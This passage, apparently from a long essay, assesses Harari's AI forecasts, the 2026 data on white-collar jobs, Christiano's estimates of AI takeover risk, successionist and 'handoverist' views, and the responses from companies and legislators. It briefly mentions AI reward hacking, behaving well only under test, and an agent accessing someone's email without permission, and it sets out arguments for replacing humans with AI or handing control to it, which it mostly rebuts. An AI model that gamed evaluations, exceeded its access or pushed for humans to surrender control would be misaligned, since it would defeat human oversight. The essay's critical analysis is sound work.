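Harari's comparison with animals is also poor because AI companies make their systems and try to shape what they pursue, whereas chickens did not make humans or have any say in what humans would want. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the technical problem as one of shaping what AI systems pursue. Greater intelligence would not make a system harder to correct if it wanted people to be able to correct it, and the system might even help them. Engineers can also copy a system, test it thousands of times and go back to an earlier version, which an employer cannot do with an employee.

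But engineers don't write motives directly into a system. They train it, which is closer to breeding than to design. Much of the training rewards answers that people rate highly, a method that Christiano helped to invent. Hinton points out that a system can learn to earn high ratings without adopting the goals the raters intended. A system that can recognise a test may also behave well only during the test.

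The historical record is therefore weaker evidence than Harari suggests. It consists largely of one very clever species, ours, and the animals we dominate, none of which designed us. His advice not to race requires only the more defensible claims that nobody has yet shown how to control a far more intelligent agent, and that companies should not build one until somebody has.

### The forecasts of 2016 after ten years

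Harari's second premise, that machines will surpass us, looked much more speculative in 2016. By December 2026 there were striking results in several fields:

- In mathematics, djbinder (December 2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.
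- In software, Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gave its new model's score on FrontierCode 2.0 as 49.1 per cent. The test grades whether the person in charge of a project would accept the AI's changes.
- In weather forecasting, Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that Google DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of that season's storms up to 30 per cent better than official forecasts at five days.

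These results come from different systems rather than a single superhuman mind, and the hurricane model can't prove a theorem. The language models that prove theorems and write software are much more general, though even the best one failed about half the time on the coding test. The mathematical results are a problem for the judge David Hodgson's view that scientists need consciousness to weigh inconclusive reasons. Although a proof can be checked by following rules, finding one requires judging which of many approaches is promising, and machines now do this better than most specialists.

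The results of 2026 have proved that people can use a machine's intelligence without knowing whether it feels anything. They haven't proved Harari right about intelligence without consciousness, because nobody has an agreed test for consciousness in a machine. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are poor evidence either way, since it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Harari guessed in 2015 that machines might not become conscious for 500 years, but he had no good evidence for that figure, and the 2026 results haven't provided any.

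Harari now worries more about what people will believe. According to the cnyes summary, he warns that AI systems, unlike animals, will know about the debate over their rights and try to influence it. That is a good reason to distrust what they say about themselves. But if a machine ever did suffer, applying the rule he favours against feigning consciousness would require a way to tell false reports from true ones.

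His other forecasts have a mixed record:

| Forecast, 2015 to 2017 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Humans are very likely to upgrade themselves into gods within a century or two | Nobody has engineered a healthy person's abilities beyond the human range |
| Self-driving vehicles will put taxi, bus and truck drivers out of work | Driverless taxis operate in several cities, but most drivers still have jobs |
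| Telemarketers and insurance underwriters have a 99 per cent chance of losing their jobs to algorithms by 2033 | Seven years remain |
| People have no third kind of ability to fall back on once machines do physical and mental work | Machines do a lot of mental work, but people still do most building, nursing and repair |
| Specialists are easier to replace than hunter-gatherers | So far correct, since AI has advanced faster in office work than in varied physical work |

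The last forecast has held up better than Harari's more famous example of the taxi driver. A driver has to cope with cyclists, roadworks and drunk passengers, so his work is more like a hunter-gatherer's than it seems. A junior analyst who works with documents on a screen all day is easier to replace.

### The missing office workers

If the useless class is emerging, employment figures should show it. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a report called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They projected the growth in white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 forward to the present. On that trend the United States would now have about 33.4 million such jobs, but it has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing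 jobs*.

The number combines an actual fall of about 700,000 in white-collar employment since April 2023 with 800,000 jobs that would exist if the old trend had continued. The 800,000 depends on how the trend line is drawn, and would disappear if the true path were only 2.4 per cent lower. The years from 2005 to 2019 also included a severe recession and a long recovery, so a different starting date would change the trend.

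According to the report, employers aren't laying these workers off, and the "missing" people were never hired. The report also cautions that AI may not explain the whole gap, because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could have had similar effects. The timing supports this caution, because when white-collar employment began to fall, ChatGPT was about five months old and could do few office jobs from start to finish, while American interest rates had risen from almost zero to nearly 5 per cent in little more than a year.

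Their figures on job advertisements point more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely. It had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Because this is a share, a general fall in hiring wouldn't lower it by itself. But firms often cut junior posts first when they need to save money, and some of the industries that use AI most, such as software, had also hired heavily during the pandemic. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

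Other evidence counts against a useless class, at least so far. The rest of the American economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment was falling. Guastella's *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (2026) cites another Burning Glass analysis, which found that people without degrees may have their best job market in years. Community College Daily's *Metro areas face shortages in middle-skills workforce* (2026) reports a Georgetown University projection that all 55 of the largest American metropolitan areas will be short of qualified workers in certain occupations. The missing 1.5 million jobs amount to about 1 per cent of American employment. Some of them may only be mislabelled, since Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* notes that standard data can miss some of the jobs that new technologies create.

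In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. They still expect about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) to need new jobs, and think only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce. On these figures, many people would face hardship but would not be useless, because employers would still want them if they could retrain. The projection depends on how quickly firms automate, and it would fail if machines took over the new jobs as quickly as the old ones.

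Harari's forecast therefore hasn't come true, and the American data don't yet show that it is starting to. A slowdown in hiring could be an early sign, but it could also reflect a weak market for office workers. A lasting fall in both wages and employment among people of working age, across many occupations at once, would be clearer evidence. Politics will also affect whether that happens. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, to use the gains from AI to pay for jobs in caregiving, education and public services, so that people whom the market doesn't need would still have work.

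### How likely is a takeover?

People could lose control of AI while most of them still have jobs. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He formerly led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers rushed ahead without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his estimate of near 50 per cent over three years if the companies take no proactive steps.

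He starts from an intelligence explosion like the one I. J. Good described, and thinks that at some point during it people will quite likely be unable to control what they are producing. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. If only a superintelligent system could take over, these figures imply that he gives such a system a more than 30 per cent chance of doing so. According to Patel, he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent system, and the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem as they improve.

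In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports part of what changed Christiano's mind, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because otherwise a rival could steal the work of a company that slowed down for safety and race ahead. He concedes that few people share this view. His percentages are personal judgements, since there are no past takeovers to calculate a rate from. But he knows the technology well, and a warning about AI from a board member of an AI company is hard to dismiss as self-interested.

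The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave reasons for doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. They argue that humans came to dominate the planet through tools and institutions that took a long time to build, as well as through bigger brains, and that AI will also give people better tools. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because hospitals, banks and armies have to test it, insure it and reorganise around it. They also doubt that it can greatly outperform trained people at predicting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests, since the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves and not from a lack of intelligence. They think organisations can limit what an AI system may do, as they already limit employees and software, without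 first solving the problem of its goals.

The employment figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow change better than they fit a sudden takeover. The mathematical results count against that account less than it may seem, because a proof doesn't need customers, licences or building permits. Their argument is weakest where a system could gain power without first being adopted across the economy. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could already be too capable for people to control, and the agent in the British test broke into someone's email without permission. The limits Narayanan and Kapoor recommend also work only if companies enforce them. Christiano says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

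## Would artificial successors be welcome? The dispute up to 2026

Christiano and his critics disagree about how likely an AI takeover is, but neither side wants one. Most public arguments about AI are like this. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that guests who disagreed about whether AI endangers humanity differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the dangers are manageable, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

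Successionists reject that shared assumption and think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial beings to replace humans. Better forecasts can't settle the dispute with them, because a successionist could accept all of Christiano's figures and welcome the outcome.

### Page, Sutton and Faggella

Moravec was calling robots humanity's children in the 1980s, but the view became widely known through an argument between Google's co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and in 2015 he accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue at a party, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and expected a good outcome as long as nobody tried to stop or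 enslave the new minds. These accounts come from Musk and Tegmark, and Page might describe his position differently.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, has openly defended succession. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and asks people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In a 2025 interview with Patel, he divided cosmic history into four stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now producing designed beings. He said animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, but the designer of a mind understands it and can change it. This contrast doesn't fit present AI systems well, because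 engineers train them and often can't explain what they do. Sutton complained in the same interview that language models are too complex and uncontrolled to be a good way of doing science.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an artificial mind so capable and valuable that people should gladly let it determine the future of life. At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asked why people should not let AI carry the flame if it could take it further. Shapiro (2026), who used to hold a similar view, writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes humans have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

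Successionists disagree about what people should do now. Sutton expects succession whatever people do and wants any change to be voluntary, so he would accept it more than push for it. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even if that harms humanity. Faggella has reason to be more patient than Verdon because he wants humanity's successor to be worthy. When the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him for NonZero Newsletter (2026), they discussed which kinds of succession to avoid as well as which to seek.

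Other people want humans to become the successors. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many in Silicon Valley reject replacement by independent machines but hope that transformed versions of themselves will take over, for instance by uploading their minds. The investor Peter Thiel may be an example. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres recounts how Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes and added that he wanted technology to transform people's hearts, minds and bodies. Torres thinks this succession by descent would end just as badly for everyone else, since posthumans would have no reason to spend resources on people who were useless to them. Torres assumes here that posthumans would value others only for their usefulness. People today spend a good deal on caring for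 elderly relatives and protecting wild tigers, though they have also unintentionally driven many species extinct.

Nobody has a reliable count of successionists. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, according to Vox. One researcher from a major AI company said he didn't mind if no humans survived, because companies had trained AI on human writing and so the human spirit would live on. But attending the symposium doesn't imply agreement, and the former congressman Brad Carson went to disagree. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports hearing people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, though she doesn't think the view is common. She also believes that Musk has come to share it. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success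 for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system), but one sentence on social media is thin evidence of what he wants.

### Minds, species and the missing test for consciousness

Page's charge of speciesism depends on an argument that has a good deal of force:

1. What makes a being matter morally is its mind, not its species or the material it is made of.
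2. An artificial being could have a mind as rich as a human one, or richer.
3. So it would be mere prejudice to favour humans over such a being because they are human.

Warren would have accepted the first premise, since she was willing to call a self-aware robot a person. The second premise is much less certain, because a successor could be intelligent and feel nothing, like the machines that Harari's Dataists would accept. Much depends on whether the successor is conscious, since in Faggella's own image an unconscious machine would put the flame out.

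Philosophers have looked for a test of whether a machine is a person since the early days of computing. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris 2022) describes Michael Scriven's 1960 proposal to teach a robot English, teach it not to lie, and then ask it whether it is a person. The first robot to answer yes would qualify. This test no longer works because chatbots' talk of feelings comes from human writing. Philosophers have not settled the matter by argument either. Daniel Dennett thought humans were themselves made of tiny robotic parts, so a machine could in principle be conscious. John Searle replied to claims of this kind that a program may appear to understand something without understanding it.

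A successionist can answer that a small chance of an enormous good is worth taking. Suppose a future run by humans is worth 1, a future run by machines is worth 100 if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't, and the chance that they are conscious is 5 per cent. Replacing humans now has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is five times as much as keeping them. But suppose that people wait until they can tell, and hand over only if the machines turn out to be conscious. The expected value is then

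0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95.

Waiting is better unless the delay destroys about a fifth of the value of the machines' future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even someone who cares only about the total value of the future should put safety far ahead of speed. By his estimate, cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. So anyone who shares Faggella's aim has a strong reason to oppose Verdon's haste. The case for waiting assumes that a test will eventually exist. If none ever does, people could wait forever, and a successionist would count that as a great loss.

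Even if machines were certainly conscious, Page's argument would show only that they matter as much as people do. That is a reason not to mistreat them, but it doesn't follow that people should disappear. Two families also matter equally, and that gives neither a reason to give the other its house.

### Hedonium and the one-galaxy compromise

To get from equality to replacement, a successionist has to claim that artificial minds would contain *more* value than ours. Bostrom examined an extreme version of this claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked what a superintelligent machine would do if it always did what was morally right and if hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most pleasure minus pain, were true. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out the reasoning,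 which goes roughly like this:

1. The right act is the one that produces the most pleasure, after subtracting pain.
2. Some arrangement of matter produces more pleasure per kilogram and second than any other. Bostrom calls it hedonium.
3. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement.
4. So the machine ought to turn all the matter it can reach into hedonium, including us.

Bostrom was showing that "do what is right" might be a fatal instruction to give a powerful machine, not recommending this outcome. He then suggested a compromise in which the machine would set aside "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", for humans, other animals and whatever they might become, and convert the rest of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, to pleasure.

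The preserve would reduce the possible pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion. A strict utilitarian would still have to refuse it, because one more galaxy of hedonium is an immense amount of pleasure. Bostrom was inclined to prefer the compromise, and admitted that anyone who does so doesn't always put morality first. For everyone else, the example counts against replacement. If the universe has room for both, new minds can flourish without people giving up their own place, so believing such minds would be wonderful is no reason to get rid of humans.

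The argument also treats people as containers of pleasure. If a doctor painlessly killed a gloomy patient and used the money saved to help a couple have a cheerful child, total pleasure might go up, but the patient would have lost everything, and someone else's happiness wouldn't compensate her. People now alive have the same kind of claim against any plan to replace them, however good their replacements would be.

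A peaceful succession, in which people freely stopped having children and left the world to machines, would wrong nobody in this way, but the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a reason to think that something would still be wrong. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he imagined that everyone had become infertile, so that nobody died early but no one came after them. He thought many people would lose heart, because much of what they do, from medical research to keeping up a tradition, makes sense to them only if others will carry it on. Machines might carry on some of these projects. A mathematician might be content to leave them her unsolved problems, but someone who has spent her life teaching children to sing in Welsh would probably want Welsh children to carry on the tradition.

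### Whether cleverer minds would be better ones

Some successionists think that AI systems could become our moral superiors, and that aligning them (shaping their aims to fit human values) would therefore be wrong. But greater intelligence doesn't guarantee moral superiority. Häggström uses the standard example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will judge the change by its current goal and decline, because switching would mean fewer paperclips. It may understand ethics better than any philosopher and still not be motivated to act ethically.

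For intelligence to lead to goodness by itself, Häggström argues, three disputed philosophical claims would all have to be true:

- there are objective moral truths;
- any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them;
- any such being that discovers them will act on them.

He is sceptical of the combination but doesn't rule it out. It wouldn't necessarily save us either, because hedonistic utilitarianism might be objectively true.

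A successionist can reply that engineers could deliberately build a good successor rather than rely on intelligence alone. That is sensible, but it requires the alignment that some successionists reject. If it is wrong to influence what the new minds value, their makers must leave it to luck whether those minds are worthy successors. Patel suggested to Sutton that people should at least give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that parents teach honesty without having settled the foundations of ethics.

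### Artificial minds as children

Sutton thinks people could regard artificial minds as they regard younger generations, who replace their elders and end up with values that puzzle their grandparents. He feels that people can choose to call these minds "our offspring" and be proud of them, or to say that they aren't us and be horrified. He warned against feeling that humans should always get their way because they were here first.

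Patel replied that kinship isn't much comfort, because what matters is how the successors would behave. The Nazis were human, and nobody who expected the next generation to be Nazis would calmly hand over power to them just because they were related.

The comparison also fails because people who grow old are succeeded by their own children, along with everyone else's. If machines inherited instead, the products of a few companies would take the place of the children now at school. A man may be happy to leave his farm to his daughter, but he would object if his neighbours named their robot as his heir. Sutton is right that adoption shows kinship can be partly a matter of choice, but adoptive parents choose for themselves, and nobody can make that choice for eight billion people.

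### From "it will happen" to "it should happen"

Sutton's case for accepting succession begins with a forecast in four steps:

1. No government or organisation controls the world, and there is no consensus about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

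He concludes that succession by AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. The first step is true, but countries can restrain themselves without a world government. They have almost eliminated the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and no country has openly tried to clone people. AI is more profitable than cloning and harder to replace than a refrigerant, so these examples show only that "inevitable" is too strong. The fourth step is uncertain for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave when they distinguished intelligence from power.

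Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't follow that succession is good. Doctors treat pneumonia even though everyone eventually dies. Sutton doesn't outright infer that succession is good because it is inevitable. He admits that some kinds would be bad, and asks how people should feel about a change they can't prevent. Accepting such a change is often wise. But his four steps don't determine when succession will come, what the successors will be like or how they will treat people. People may still be able to influence these things, so someone who accepted all four steps could consistently campaign to delay succession by 500 years.

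His forecast that succession is inevitable also conflicts with his wish that change should be voluntary. If succession needs people's consent, it is far from inevitable, because most people would refuse. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders promote a story of inevitability, along with the idea that only they can protect people from what they are building. Voters and officials who believe this story are less likely to try to stop anything, which can help make it true.

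*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay, offers a psychological explanation of why the view appeals to people who build AI. They want to believe that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good, yet many also think their work could be catastrophic. Believing that replacement would be good resolves this conflict. The explanation may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and people who argue for human survival also have a personal stake in the question.

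### Bernard Williams on taking our own side

Most of these replies accept that an impartial judge should decide between humans and their successors, and dispute only what the judge would decide. The English philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether such a judge exists. His essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, three years after his death, was about animals and imaginary aliens, but its argument applies just as well to machines.

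Williams agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thought nothing does, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. In his view, people who give special weight to human beings are acting on a loyalty, not making a false claim about humanity's cosmic rank. The fact that someone is a human being can be a reason to help them, without any further fact about their intelligence or feelings. He thought this differed from racism, because racists seldom say merely that someone is black. They justify themselves with false claims about intelligence or character.

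Williams then imagined visitors from space who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They study our history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. Some humans might find the visitors' reasoning excellent and agree to go. Williams thought the only question left then would be "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who made the word "speciesism" famous, answered that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone who doubts that their side is right. A white person in a segregated town could have heard it from his neighbours. Singer thinks we should instead ask what the right thing to do is, and give equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them.

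Singer is right that loyalty can't excuse everything. A father may rescue his own daughter before a stranger's, but he may not kill the stranger's child to get her a kidney. With the same limits, loyalty to humans doesn't permit cruelty to conscious machines. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. But loyalty does permit people to keep what they have. The father isn't a bigot for declining to give his house to a more deserving family. People can also avoid the problem of slavery by not creating conscious machines, which wrongs nobody, since a being that never exists has no complaint.

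Williams's aliens are harder to answer than most real cases would be, because he makes them right by every standard except loyalty. If humans were torturing billions of other beings and couldn't stop, it would be hard to say that loyalty should settle the matter. Critics of factory farming think this is close to the truth. Even then, the obvious remedy would be to stop the torture, not to remove the human race.

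### What follows if humans have no essence

Successionists can try to use the work of Hull and other critics of essentialism. If no inner essence makes someone human, they can argue, then nothing deep separates us from our successors, and resisting them seems arbitrary. This argument does weaken the case of opponents who want to keep machines from power because machines lack Factor X or because human nature is sacred. Those opponents have to explain what that nature is, and attempts to do so have failed.

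But people can be loyal to a group whose members share no essence. Members of a family may have no trait in common that outsiders lack, and people don't usually think this makes it arbitrary to care about their relatives. On Hull's account, ancestry decides who is human, as it decides who belongs to a family, so his view fits Williams's position fairly well. It also distinguishes the two kinds of succession, because enhanced great-grandchildren would still be relatives, however strange they became, while a robot would be one only if people chose to adopt it.

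Ancestry alone matters little morally, as Patel's remark about the Nazis shows, and a kind robot would be a better neighbour than a cruel human relative. The strongest objections to succession concern particular people. Those now alive don't want to die or lose their say in how they live, and they care about their children, their languages and their unfinished work. None of these concerns depends on the concept of a species. Sigal Samuel of Vox similarly answers the successionists that value is always value *to someone*, and that "we're valuable to us". She doesn't want to keep humanity exactly as it is, because people have been changing themselves since they took up farming.

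These objections are strong against an imposed succession but weaker against one that people choose freely over many generations. Disagreement about a freely chosen succession depends on what people are attached to. Agar's claim that some things are valuable only for beings like us would give humans a reason to decline, but a machine would not have to share that reason.

### Handing over control

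A larger group than the successionists wants humans to survive but give up control. Teslo calls this view handoverism. Her main example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. This would still be succession by displacement, even if everyone lived comfortably, as in Bernal's human zoo.

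Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI, though this is one person's impression and not a survey. Connor Williams adds that the public strongly dislikes the idea. The case for a handover is mostly defensive. If superintelligence is coming anyway, a trustworthy guardian may be safer than rival governments and companies each having their own superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes a handover but thinks every alternative he knows of is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence at all.

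The dispute became public on 25 November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies objected to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Connor Williams doubted the denial because of Amodei's earlier essays and more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public.

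Five days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They wanted limits even on a perfectly aligned system, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Because they count the loss of control as a harm in itself, their position rejects Sutton's proposal and also Alexander's, even though Alexander would hand over control only to an AI that was good enough.

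They would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and as human capabilities grow. The second condition resembles Harari's techno-humanism. Enhancement has achieved so little that it is unlikely to justify much of a rise soon, unless people who use AI tools count as more capable. The gap between AI and human capabilities is also hard to measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) covers the proposal, for which OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity as a measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is a poor guide to whether it could deceive its overseers or seize a power grid.

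The statement is not binding, and OpenAI is still trying to build smarter systems. On the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced some steps that Anthropic would take alone. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These commitments are real, but the delays are very short compared with the several decades that, according to NUS News, Sutton expected it would take to develop superintelligent agents.

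Some American legislators want to make the decision for the companies. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the headline suggests, the magazine thinks the list of traits is broad enough to cover existing products. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, would allow superintelligence in stages. The bill has not become law, and an American ban would not bind companies in other countries. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the process Good described in 1965.
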